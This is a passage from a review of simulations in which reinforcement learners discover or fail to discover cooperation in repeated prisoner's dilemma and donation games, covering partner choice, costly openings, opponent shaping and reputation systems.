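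When all agents had the same learning rate, 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it moved towards generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. At the start, every learner gains by cooperating less, whether its partner has cooperated or defected. The fast learners soon become defectors, while the slow ones have barely changed. Against a population of defectors, forgiving defection greatly lowers a learner's payoff, but returning cooperation hardly affects it because partners so rarely cooperate. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving but continue to reciprocate, and enough of them end up near tit-for-tat to draw the rest back to cooperation.

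Population size mainly affected how predictable the outcome was. With 10 agents, some runs reached cooperation and others didn't under the same settings. With 1,000, the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the result. When the researchers disturbed some agents' strategies, populations with mixed learning rates returned to near-complete reciprocity in all 500 runs, while populations with equal learning rates never recovered it.

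These agents have a lot of contact, since each plays all the others before every adjustment. If they met only a few partners, their adjustments would be noisier, and it is unclear whether that would help or hurt cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin found that random noise in the adjustments rescued a population with equal learning rates from defection, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting.

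One simulation does vary the number of partners. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, placed 100 learners on a network where each played only its neighbours. Each game was either repeated or lasted one round, and learners could give up some of their payoff to find out which. As the probability of repetition rose from 0 to 1, the rate at which learners cooperated without checking rose from about 0.1 to almost 1. Learners with two neighbours switched to cooperating without checking only when more than half the games were repeated, while those with more neighbours switched at a lower probability of repetition. In an earlier version of the model, where agents copied successful neighbours, having few neighbours helped cooperation.

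Mastrandrea and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It may occur because their learners compare the average payoffs of cooperating and defecting within the same round. A learner with two neighbours often tries only one action and learns nothing, or tries each once and compares just two games. If so, the learners with few partners had too little data. More partners may not help in every design. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites a study in which cooperation emerged only when players interacted and learned within overlapping local neighbourhoods. We can't infer much from either result about whether learners in Mastrandrea and colleagues' setting could discover reciprocity from scratch, because those learners choose between two ready-made strategies, tit-for-tat and always defecting, and receive the payoff of a whole repeated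 game at once.

### Short relationships favour selfish learners

Purely selfish learning does so badly in pairs that a different learning rule might replace it. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), using a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Only about 6% of 100,000 pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation. The alternative learner tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players are earning similar amounts, and otherwise tries to reduce the difference between them. When a selfish learner was paired with one of these learners, most pairs ended up cooperating.

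Starting from mutual defection, a learner using the rule occasionally cooperates, though this lowers its own payoff, and becomes more responsive, until even a selfish partner gains by cooperating. Both aims are necessary. A learner that aimed only for a high total was exploited, and one that aimed only for equality ended up with equally low payoffs.

Giving up reward to teach a partner benefits an agent only if the two keep interacting for long enough. In the simulations, the two learning rules competed in a population where the more successful one spread. When partners had fewer than about 20 chances to adjust their strategies, selfish learning won. With more than about 60, the alternative took over even from a small initial share. In between, whichever rule was common enough at the start won. Each adjustment followed a game of about 1,000 rounds, so 20 adjustments took about 20,000 rounds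 with the same partner. The thresholds would differ for other learning methods, but any agent that gives up reward to teach its partner gets nothing back if the partner meets someone else next.

### Learning the conventions of a population

A newcomer could avoid some of this trial and error by studying how the members of a population already deal with each other. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, worked out how much data this takes. The newcomer has records of K past interactions between members, and must then interact for T rounds with a member it has never met.

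The difficulty comes from conventions that work like a password. Suppose there are A possible actions. For the first k − 1 rounds, each member plays a nearly random sequence of the A − 1 ordinary ones. In round k, its partner has to respond with the action that the convention assigns to that sequence. If the response is wrong, the member plays the remaining action for the rest of the interaction, which leaves it with nothing. A newcomer can copy the right response to a sequence that appears in its records, but for any other sequence it has to guess. The partner's expected loss is at least

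(T − k)/e × (A − 2)/(A − 1) × min{ 1/2, ((A − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(2K + 1) }.

With 11 actions and a five-round handshake, there are 10,000 possible sequences. Bringing the last factor down to 1% then takes about 500,000 recorded interactions, or 5 million if the handshake is one round longer.

The data needed still grow exponentially even if members always do nearly as well as their best single action would have done in hindsight. But when members learn this way, the newcomer can imitate them just long enough to find out what kind of partner it has, and then commit to a fixed way of playing, to which the partner learns a good reply. The data needed then grow exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, which can be much shorter than the full interaction.

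This result concerns coordination more than temptation. With only two actions, the formula above gives zero, so it places no limit on learning in the prisoner's dilemma. The commitment strategy does not help there either, because defecting is the best reply to any fixed way of playing. Where a handshake does matter, it takes up a larger share of the interaction when meetings are rare. If a pair will meet only six times, a five-round handshake leaves one round for everything else.

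### Learners that influence their partners

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, some methods account for the partner learning too. They train an agent to steer what the partner learns, an approach called opponent shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent plays a series of games with the same partner, which updates its strategy after each game. The agent remembers the whole series and updates only at the end, so its reward includes the effect of its early moves on what the partner learned.

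This depends on having enough influence over the partner. The partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a single move affects its update only slightly, and less as the batch grows. Meulemans and colleagues compensate by adding up these small effects across the batch, which is possible because the same agent plays in all of the games. When 20 agents are matched at random, Alice provides only one nineteenth of Bob's experience. The rest comes from agents she doesn't control, and she may not be there to benefit from what he learns.

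Influencing a partner also doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. When one learner was a shaper, playing five successive 20-round games against a partner that updated after each game, the shaper learned to exploit its partner. In a version of the game designed to favour cooperation, shaping raised the joint payoff. The trained pairs performed similarly in games of other lengths, but they were tested after the partner had been shaped, so the result doesn't show that shaping works with less contact.

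Two shapers can nevertheless push each other into cooperating. The best strategy against a partner that adapts is often extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share. If both sides try this, each rewards the other for cooperating more. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in learners with no shaping built in. Each learner played half of its 100-round games against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. It had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it was facing, and adapt during the game.

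Learners trained this way cooperated with each other. They ended in mutual defection in two comparison runs, one without the fixed strategies and one in which each learner was told at the start what kind of partner it faced. In the theory of repeated games, recognising a partner makes cooperation easier to sustain, but here it removed the need to adapt during the game, and adapting had made the learners open to influence. But training was not always stable. With one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs that started out as extortioners began to cooperate and later fell back into defection.

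Since partners change after every game, this method comes closest to what agents who rarely meet would need, but it still relies on each game being long. Early in training, learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more only later in the game. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds to approximate endless play, and did not report how the learners fare in much shorter games. One of their algorithms also chooses its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. If 20 agents were matched at random each round, the average wait to meet the same partner again would be longer than that.

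The table gives the amount of contact in four of these studies, and how long an agent in a randomly matched group of 20 would take to meet one particular partner as many times.

| Study | Contact with one partner | Rounds needed among 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Schaefer | 1,000,000 rounds | 19 million |
| McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin | About 10,000 rounds, then a new partner | 190,000 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Five games of 20 rounds per training trial | 1,900 |
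| Weis and colleagues | 100 rounds, then a new partner | 1,900 |

At δ = 0.98, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is barely worthwhile for these 20 agents, and two that have just met can expect to meet only 2.6 more times.

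## Simulations: learners who can keep or leave a partner

If 20 agents pair off at random in every round, Alice meets Bob about once in 19 rounds. If they choose to stay together, they meet again in the next round. At δ = 0.9, staying together raises the effective discount factor D between their meetings from 0.32 to 0.9, well above the 0.5 that grim trigger needs, and the number of other agents no longer matters. Alice also has to remember only what her current partner has done.

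Out-for-Tat, a simple rule for using this freedom, is to leave a partner who defects and stay with one who cooperates. It protects Alice from repeated exploitation, but it is a weak punishment because a cheat can defect against Bob, leave before he retaliates and start again with Carol, who doesn't know what happened. If everyone else cooperates with strangers, an agent who does this every round earns 5 a round instead of 3. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves that therefore no equilibrium exists in which everyone cooperates at a first meeting, however patient the agents are.

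### A costly opening

The theoretical answer is to make the start of every relationship unrewarding, so that a cheat who leaves has to go through it again. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, studied agents who follow an agreed sequence of actions with each partner. If one deviates from the sequence, the other leaves, and both start it again with someone new. The unrewarding opening rounds are called the hazing period.

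Suppose the sequence is h rounds of mutual defection followed by cooperation for good. Alice reaches the first cooperative round and defects, which gains her T − R. She then spends the next h rounds with a new partner earning P, when she could have been earning R with the old one. After that she is back where she would have been. Cheating doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(D + D² + … + Dʰ).

Each opening round thus works as one round of punishment. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, one opening defection is never enough. A serial cheat would earn 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. This averages 3, the same as cooperating, but any agent that is less than infinitely patient would prefer to cheat. Two opening defections are enough when D + D² ≥ 1, or D ≥ 0.618. Longer openings lower the threshold towards 0.5 but leave less of the relationship for cooperation. The table gives the shortest opening that works and the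 average payoff, 1 + 2Dʰ.

| Effective discount factor within a partnership | Expected rounds together | Opening defections needed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 2.62 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2 | 2.92 |

The 20 agents who could not cooperate at δ = 0.9 when paired at random can get most of the benefit of cooperation by staying with the same partner, even though they know nothing about new partners.

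Partners can lose less in the opening rounds if the game allows partial cooperation. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) gives an example in which two partners get 8 each for full cooperation, 2 each for partial cooperation and 1 each for defection. Defecting earns 17 against a full cooperator and 11 against a partial one. The partners defect in the first round, cooperate partially in the second and fully from the third. An agent who cheats each new partner in the second round and then leaves averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6, and one who waits until the third averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3 ≈ 6.7. Both are below the 8 that a patient agent gets by staying. If the partners went straight from defection to full cooperation, a cheat would average (1 + 17)/2 = 9 and the arrangement would fail.

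In the prisoner's dilemma, finding the opening that sacrifices the least payoff only requires counting defections. Berker and Conitzer proved that the problem is NP-hard in games with many actions, so no known method solves every case quickly, but theirs is fast when the payoffs are small whole numbers. Fleischmann and colleagues found that the opening with the smallest sacrifice can also be unfair, because in some games that treat both players alike, one partner has to give up more than the other.

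### Other reasons not to leave

Economists had earlier found other things that could keep a cheat from leaving. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, assumed that some members of the population are too short-sighted to cooperate. Partners first test each other and cooperate only if the test succeeds. The short-sighted members make cooperation possible, because anyone who leaves a good partner risks meeting one of them. Adding patient people therefore has a drawback, because it makes good partners easier to replace.

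Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara showed that identical agents can create the same risk if they use different openings. In their model, each agent survives a round with probability δ, so D is δ², the chance that both partners survive. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.98, their formulas give a stable population in which about 94% of the agents looking for a partner open with one defection and 6% open with two. When the two kinds meet, the agent that opens with one defection cooperates in the second round, gets the sucker's payoff and leaves. One opening defection is not quite enough of a deterrent by itself, and the risk of such a meeting makes up the difference. Agents average 2.91 a round, compared with 2.84 if all of them opened with two defections. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara proved that, in general, a stable mixture of this sort earns more than any stable population in which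 everyone uses the same opening.

A shortage of partners can make the opening unnecessary. If a cheat had to spend one round alone earning nothing, it would gain 2 now and lose 3 in the next round, so agents with D of at least 2/3 could cooperate from the start. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) found that the opening is shorter when partners can write each other reference letters confirming that they had reached cooperation. Partners are willing to write these letters even at some loss to themselves.

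None of these models shows that cooperation has to appear. A population whose members always defect and stay with partners who also defect is stable too. A population of agents who defect once and then leave is unstable, because a few agents who defect once, stay and then cooperate lose nothing against the others and do better with each other.

### Twenty learners and no information about strangers

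An agent who is free to leave can cheat a partner and move on, but can also get away from a partner who cheats. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated the evolution of strategies with and without the option to leave. Substantially more cooperation evolved when agents could leave, partly because cooperators tended to end up together.

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) tested whether Q-learners could discover such an arrangement by trial and error. They simulated 20 learners with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, in episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, partners play one game and then decide whether to stay. If either leaves, both go into a pool and get new partners at random.

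A learner knows nothing about a new partner, so at a first meeting it has just one pair of estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. At later meetings it also sees the partner's last move. It uses the same table of estimates for all partners, so experience with Bob also changes how it treats Carol. A learner cannot choose to defect only in the last round of an episode, because the table doesn't include the round number.

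The learning rule also reduces the credit assignment problem that defeats simple Q-learners under random matching. At the end of an episode, the learner moves each estimate it used 5% of the way towards the total payoff it collected from when it used that estimate. If Alice cheats Bob and he leaves, the poor rounds that follow count against her decision to cheat. The learner never stops exploring, but it explores less as the difference between two estimates grows. A learner that rates one action 3 points above the other chooses it 95% of the time.

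Under random matching, the learners soon settled on defection. When they could leave a partner, cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes and stayed there. The learners went through five phases on the way.

| Episodes | First meeting with a partner | Later meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Learners start to defect, and most stay | Some shift to defection, and many still leave whatever the partner does |
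| 100 to 10,000 | Little change | Defection spreads, and some learners begin to use Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Little change | Out-for-Tat becomes the main rule for leaving |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Little change | Steady cooperation and tit-for-tat replace defection |
| After 1 million | Most defect and stay | Cooperation stabilises, with a mix of Out-for-Tat and always staying |

The order makes sense because each step changes which choices earn more in the next. Defecting against a stranger earns 1 or 2 more immediately, and future partners never find out. Every learner also has at least one first meeting per episode, so learners quickly learn to defect against strangers. Once strangers defect, leaving a partner means facing another defection, so learners start to stay. They get regular experience of later meetings only after this change.

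Agents learn Out-for-Tat before they learn to cooperate because it benefits defectors too. A defector gets 1 a round from another defector and 5 from a cooperator, so it should keep a cooperator, and it loses little by leaving a defector for a stranger. Cooperating helps a learner only if its partners respond to it. Once most partners leave defectors, a learner that defects usually loses its partner, and cooperation begins to spread.

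In the early phases, many learners used the reverse of Out-for-Tat at first meetings, leaving partners who had cooperated and staying with those who had defected. This rule lets a defector hit and run, collecting 5 from a stranger who cooperates and leaving before the stranger can retaliate. When nearly all strangers defect, the rule hardly differs from always staying.

Cooperating in later meetings also requires some forgiveness. Two strict tit-for-tat players who defect at their first meeting would keep defecting, and would then separate under Out-for-Tat. One partner has to cooperate despite the first defection, which is presumably why always cooperating survived alongside tit-for-tat. Learners who always cooperated mostly also used Out-for-Tat, so a partner could exploit them only briefly.

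### Why one opening defection was enough

According to the theory of restarts, one opening defection should not be enough to deter agents from cheating and leaving under these payoffs. Suppose all of Alice's partners defect once and then cooperate. If she does the same and stays with one partner for 20 rounds, she earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58. If she instead cheats each partner at the second meeting and leaves, she earns 10 × (1 + 5) = 60.

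Russell and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of strategies in the population, which makes leaving a partner worse than merely restarting the sequence. If one new partner in ten also defects at the second meeting, the serial cheat's expected total falls to 56. An agent who cooperates after the first meeting, and leaves anyone who then defects, earns about 57.4. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's mixed populations show the same effect, although here nobody designed the mixture. Sorting strengthens the effect, because cooperators who have paired up with each other are no longer in the pool. In a representative run, this had happened by episode 5 million, so an agent returning to the pool was more likely to meet a defector than if partners were drawn from the whole population.

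The same partner changes probably limit cooperation. About 25% of the learners were still changing partners in each round, and first meetings usually end in defection, so cooperation can't rise much above 75%. If all pairs had defected once and then stayed together, 95% of games would have ended in mutual cooperation.

Russell and colleagues then gave the learners a separate set of estimates for the second meeting, so that they could behave differently at the first, the second and all later meetings. Cooperation fell to around 60% after 10 million episodes. Most learners now defected at the first two meetings and cooperated from the third. This matched the number of opening defections that restart theory requires, but learners now lost two rounds of cooperation with each change of partner instead of one. Russell and colleagues also suggest that, with more strategies present and frequent switching,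 learners found it harder to tell which behaviour would bring higher rewards in the long run.

These results all come from one payoff matrix and one population size, and Russell and colleagues call for a fuller test of how sensitive they are. A larger T would probably matter most, since it raises the reward for cheating and leaving.

### Choosing with some information

In an earlier model, from *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), learners could see a new partner's last move, even though it was made against someone else. Previous researchers had made agents follow Out-for-Tat, but these learners chose their own rule for leaving, and most learned Out-for-Tat together with tit-for-tat. They didn't need to haze newcomers, because when a cheat left, its next partner could see that it had defected and defect in response.

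Seeing one of a stranger's moves therefore serves much of the purpose of opening a partnership with a round of defection. One move is a very short record of an agent's own actions, but agents can punish a cheat by leaving, without spoiling that record. The comparison between the two models is useful because they share the game and the option to leave, and differ mainly in what an agent knows about a stranger. Cooperation emerged in both, but only the learners without this information had to go through a round of defection at the start of each partnership to reach it.

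Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave learners more information and less freedom to move. They placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four fixed neighbours. Each round, an agent chose which neighbours to play, and a game took place only if both agreed. The agent had to make the same move, cooperate or defect, against every neighbour it played. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and normally saw their neighbours' moves from the last four rounds.

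Two cooperators got 1 each, a defector got b from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. At b = 1.2, about 98% of agents cooperated. When Ren and Zeng took away the choice of neighbours, only 18% did. The agents had learned to prefer cooperative neighbours, which helped clusters of cooperators survive and grow. Cooperation also depended on how many past rounds the agents saw. Agents that saw only the last round cooperated 64% of the time at b = 1.2 and 19% at b = 1.22, while those that saw four rounds kept cooperation high at both values.

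The temptation to cheat was much weaker here than in Russell and colleagues' game. At b = 1.2, defecting against a cooperator earns 0.2 more than cooperating, which is a fifth of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the gain equals that difference. Still, cooperation on the grid fell to 29% at b = 1.26. A cooperator facing a defector also lost nothing by refusing to play, since it got 0 either way.

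Ren and Zeng's training method also gave agents information they could not have learned from their own experience. Each agent's reward depended partly on how its payoff compared with the population's average payoff for the move it had not made. The grid experiment is good evidence that choosing partners can protect cooperators once agents have enough information. It is weaker evidence about strangers, because a defector on the grid has the same four neighbours throughout and can't escape its past by moving to new ones.

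### How much time partnerships need

The learners in Russell and colleagues' simulation spent at most 20 rounds of an episode with one partner, far fewer than most learners that had to discover cooperation without partner choice. But training took five million episodes, or 100 million rounds, which would last more than three years at one round a second. Cooperation only started to replace defection after the first 2 million rounds. Agents that had already learned in a simulation could skip this stage if the partners they met later behaved like the simulated ones.

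An opening is also worthwhile only if enough time remains afterwards. In the example where one new partner in ten keeps defecting, cooperating after the first meeting beats serial cheating over 20 rounds. Over 10 rounds, serial cheating scores higher, 28 against about 27.4. The two strategies score the same at roughly 13 rounds. Learners who join late, or whose partners often leave for unrelated reasons, therefore have less reason to build a relationship, and they make strangers in the pool less reliable for everyone else.

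Partner choice also can't create meetings that the situation doesn't allow. It helps when chance keeps separating agents who could otherwise meet often. But a traveller who will take only one more taxi gains nothing from being able to keep the driver, and two firms that bid every five years can't meet sooner by agreeing to stay together. Even agents who can stay together may need many partners, as a buyer does when no single seller stocks everything. Such agents need a way to judge strangers before dealing with them, and reputation can provide it.

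## Simulations: learners who see or build reputations

In theory, a reliable record of past conduct can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least c/b, however rarely the same two agents meet. Learners still have to discover how to cooperate this way, because a label such as "good" or "bad" means nothing to them at first. A good label benefits an agent only once enough others treat good agents better than bad ones.

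### A good rule that learners ignore

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) paired ten Q-learners at random in each round of a donation game where both players are donors. After each meeting, a central observer applied a rule called stern judging, labelling each player good for helping a good partner or refusing a bad one, and bad otherwise. The learners could use both players' labels when deciding whether to help. They explored 10% of the time and trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 rounds.

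When benefits were five times costs, the learners did little better than under a useless rule that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful strategies, predict about 70% cooperation for ten agents in this situation. The learners reached only about 40% even when benefits were ten times costs.

A short calculation shows the difficulty the learners faced. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and Alice meets a good partner. Helping lowers her payoff by 1 and makes her good for the next round. That is worth 5 to her if her next partner helps only good agents, and nothing if the partner ignores labels. If a share s of her partners use the labels, helping is worthwhile when 0.99 × 5s ≥ 1, so s must be at least about 0.2. This means a learner that tries the labels loses by it until at least two of its nine possible partners use them too. With b = 10, one such partner is enough,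 which may be why some cooperation appeared there.

The labels also carry no information while everyone defects. Under stern judging, an agent who defects is labelled good if its partner was bad and bad if its partner was good. About half the population is therefore good at any time, purely by chance.

Learners also have to agree on which label to reward. Under stern judging, agents could just as well help those labelled bad and refuse those labelled good. If they all did so, everyone would always be labelled bad and would cooperate. But each agent who follows this mirror-image rule offsets one who follows the ordinary rule, because it rewards a bad label as much as the other rewards a good one. If ten agents split evenly between the two rules, each group helps only its own members, and four meetings in nine are cooperative.

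### Steering agents and imagined opponents

One remedy is to add steering agents, which do not learn and always help good partners and refuse bad ones. With b = 5 and c = 1, Anastassacos and colleagues found that the learners' cooperation suddenly became reliable once steering agents made up 20% of the population, as the calculation above suggests. The learners adopted the steering agents' rule rather than helping everyone, because helping a bad partner earns a bad label.

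Another remedy is for the designer to add an intrinsic reward to the payoff from the game. Here the intrinsic reward was the payoff the learner would get from playing against itself. This imagined game has weight w and the real one has weight 1 − w. If the learner makes the same move in both, helping changes its immediate reward by wb − c, which is positive when w exceeds c/b.

This reward raised cooperation to 75% at most. Almost 90% of the learners' strategies then depended on reputation, but some learners helped good agents and others helped bad ones. A few steering agents fixed this by showing which label to reward. With the intrinsic reward, a population needed only 5% of them to reach at least 90% cooperation. An intermediate weight worked best, though the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about which of the two payoffs it applies to. When only the imagined game counted, cooperation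 was close to 50%, because the learners got no useful signal from the real game.

The learners did much worse when they also had to work out how to judge others. After each meeting, a randomly chosen third agent labelled the two players. A judge earns nothing for a good judgement and is affected by it only through later meetings, so it has very little to learn from. Without help, the learners defected. Even when half the population were steering agents, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Adding the intrinsic reward raised cooperation to 80%.

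These learners settled on image scoring rather than stern judging in 75% of cases. Image scoring normally fails because punishers lose their own good reputation, but here half the population punished anyway.

### Uncertain payoffs and long encounters

In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) set out to study agents who meet infrequently and are unsure how far their interests conflict. Each of two players has four coins and either keeps them or puts them into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor f and divided equally between the players. At f = 1.5 this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 4 added to every payoff. At f = 3.5 contributing is better for each player whatever the other does, and at f = 0.5 both do best by keeping their coins.

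Orzan and colleagues trained a population of ten deep Q-learners. In each of 10,000 training epochs, they randomly drew two learners and a value of f between 0.5 and 3.5, and the pair played 200 rounds. Each player saw only a reading of f and, in some experiments, its partner's reputation under a version of stern judging. To make payoffs uncertain, the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each reading, so much that when f is 1.5, the reading falls below 1 in 40% of rounds.

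The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative. The last row is a calculated benchmark for a player who ignores reputation, sees the same noisy readings and maximises its own payoff in the current round. Such a player contributes when the reading is above 2.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact readings | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Noisy readings | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
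| Noisy, with reputation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Noisy, with intrinsic reward | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Noisy, with both | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Selfish benchmark, noisy readings | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The cooperation level of 0.78 before the drop to 0.16 is odd, because these learners had no reputations and simple Q-learners in the same game defected. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the learners' neural networks may have carried over habits from games with higher values of f, where contributing raises a player's own payoff. If so, there was little reciprocity for the noise to destroy, and the drop was mostly a loss of those habits.

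The recovery also looks doubtful when compared with the benchmark. With noisy readings, the learners contributed less than half as often at f = 1.5 as a purely selfish player should. Reputation raised their contributions, but not to the selfish level. The intrinsic reward raised them slightly above it, but nine tenths of the learners' reward then came from the imagined game against themselves, so they had a rather different goal. They also contributed more at f = 0.5, where contributing makes the pair worse off.

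Steering agents raised average cooperation at f = 1.5 from 0.33 to 0.41 when they made up 30% of the population, 0.64 at 50% and 0.98 at 90%. These averages appear to include the steering agents' own moves. If half the players always cooperated and the learners stayed at 0.33, the average would be about 0.67, so the figures are weak evidence that the learners changed. Combining steering agents with the intrinsic reward had a clearer benefit at f = 0.5, where wasteful contributions fell from 0.34 to 0.15 with half the population steering.

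Random matching pairs any two given agents once every 45 epochs on average, but they then play 200 rounds in a row, so Bob can repay Alice in the very next round. Orzan and colleagues never vary the length of an encounter or the time between encounters, so their results can't measure the effect of meeting rarely.

Orzan and colleagues also found that, with exact readings and stern judging, simple Q-learners reached stable cooperation at f = 1.5 without any steering agents. Benefits were only three times costs in that game, whereas the learners of Anastassacos and colleagues had failed when benefits were five times costs. Having the same partner for 200 rounds seems a likelier reason than the one Orzan and colleagues give, which is the smaller payoff gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in their game. A smaller gap should make cooperation less attractive. Their simple Q-learners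 also explored only 1% of the time, which may have helped.

### Reputation inside the reward

A designer can avoid waiting for learners to find out that a good reputation pays by making it part of the reward they learn from. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called LR2, short for Learning with Reputation Reward. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each made the same move against its four neighbours in every round. Each agent had one network for choosing moves and another for scoring its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation, P, was a running average of the scores it received, and its reward was

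payoff × [β + (1 − β)P].

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from only half its payoff. If defecting against a cooperator yields 1.3 and mutual cooperation yields 1, a defector with a reputation of 0 surrounded by cooperators learns from a payoff of 0.65 per game, while a cooperator with a perfect reputation learns from a payoff of 1.

The scoring network learns its assessment rule from the agent's own payoffs after the neighbours have adjusted to its scores, with a penalty for disagreeing with others about the same neighbour. (The published formula sums the differences between each neighbour's contribution and the average contribution. That sum is always zero, so the program presumably treats the neighbours separately.) The agents learned to give defectors scores near zero. A small penalty for disagreement worked better than none or a large one.

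In a game equivalent to b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, LR2 agents cooperated 98% of the time. Agents never cooperated if they saw only their neighbours' past moves, or if they saw reputations but learned from their plain payoffs. When b was 1.1 and c was 0.1, seeing reputations was enough for 95% cooperation. As in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues, information alone helped most when cooperators gave up little.

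Learning the scores seems to matter less than including them in the reward. Ren and colleagues also tried fixed assessment rules on the grid. As they raised the temptation to defect, cooperation fell from 80% to 11% under image scoring and from 82% to 15% under learned scoring. Stern judging produced no cooperation, perhaps because an agent makes the same move towards all four neighbours. If two are good and two are bad, helping all four earns the same average rating as refusing all four.

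Cooperation under LR2 also drops sharply when some agents don't use it. At the lowest of these temptations, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents learned from their plain payoffs, and to zero when 30% did. A bad reputation reduces the reward an LR2 agent learns from but not its payoff in the game, so an agent that ignores the adjustment escapes the punishment unless its neighbours also stop cooperating with it.

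In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reputation to set how much an agent's reward depends on its neighbours' payoffs. Their 10,000 Q-learners also play four fixed neighbours on a grid. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by a fixed amount and defecting lowers it, within limits of 0 and 1. If r is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, the agent's reward is (1 − r) times its own payoff plus r times the neighbours' average payoff.

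In their game, cooperating costs x and gives each neighbour 1 + x, and payoffs are averages over four games. An agent that switches to cooperation therefore loses x itself and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + x)/4. The switch increases its reward when

r(1 + x)/4 > (1 − r)x, or r > 4x/(1 + 5x).

At x = 0.42, the neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.54. In the simulations, the whole population could reach cooperation at costs up to about x = 0.42, and it switched abruptly to defection at higher costs. Near x = 0.47, the same settings could lead to either outcome, depending on whether a cluster of cooperators survived the early spread of defection and grew large enough to expand. The expansion took tens of millions of rounds.

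The learners in this model see only how many agents in their neighbourhood cooperated, not reputations. They don't have to punish anyone. Cooperation spreads because agents in reputable neighbourhoods start to value their neighbours' payoffs. An agent built to value only its own payoff would lack this reason to cooperate.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) added reputation to the payoff. In each round, 15 deep Q-learners split at random into three tables of five, and each makes one move against everyone at its table. Payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent's opinion of a tablemate goes up if the tablemate cooperates, goes down if the tablemate defects while the agent cooperates, and stays the same if both defect. Agents then gossip by averaging their opinions with those of others within a given distance. Each agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, is a recent average of the whole population's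 opinions of it.

Agents without reputations defected, while those with reputations cooperated about 95% of the time. This is unsurprising, because each agent's reputation was added to its reward. Defecting always gains an agent exactly 1 a round, but among cooperators, a steady defector's reputation approaches −1 and a steady cooperator's approaches 1. The defector's reward therefore approaches 3 − 1 = 2 and the cooperator's approaches 2 + 1 = 3, even if nobody treats them differently. The experiment shows that agents learn to maintain a good reputation when it is rewarded directly, but not that their partners' reactions would make one worth having.

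How far gossip travelled made little difference in this game. Wu and Silva suggest this is because each agent observes four others per round and so soon sees most of the population for itself. Another likely reason is that the reward uses a reputation averaged over everyone's opinions, however far gossip travels.

How far gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game where ten agents gather apples that stop growing back once a patch is empty. Agents can also temporarily remove each other from play. Reputation more than doubled the average harvest, and wider gossip led agents to preserve the apples for longer. Gossip across the whole population produced the largest harvest but also the least equal one. Wu and Silva attribute the inequality to everyone knowing which agents had bad reputations and being able to keep removing them from play.

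### A reputation system learned from payoffs alone

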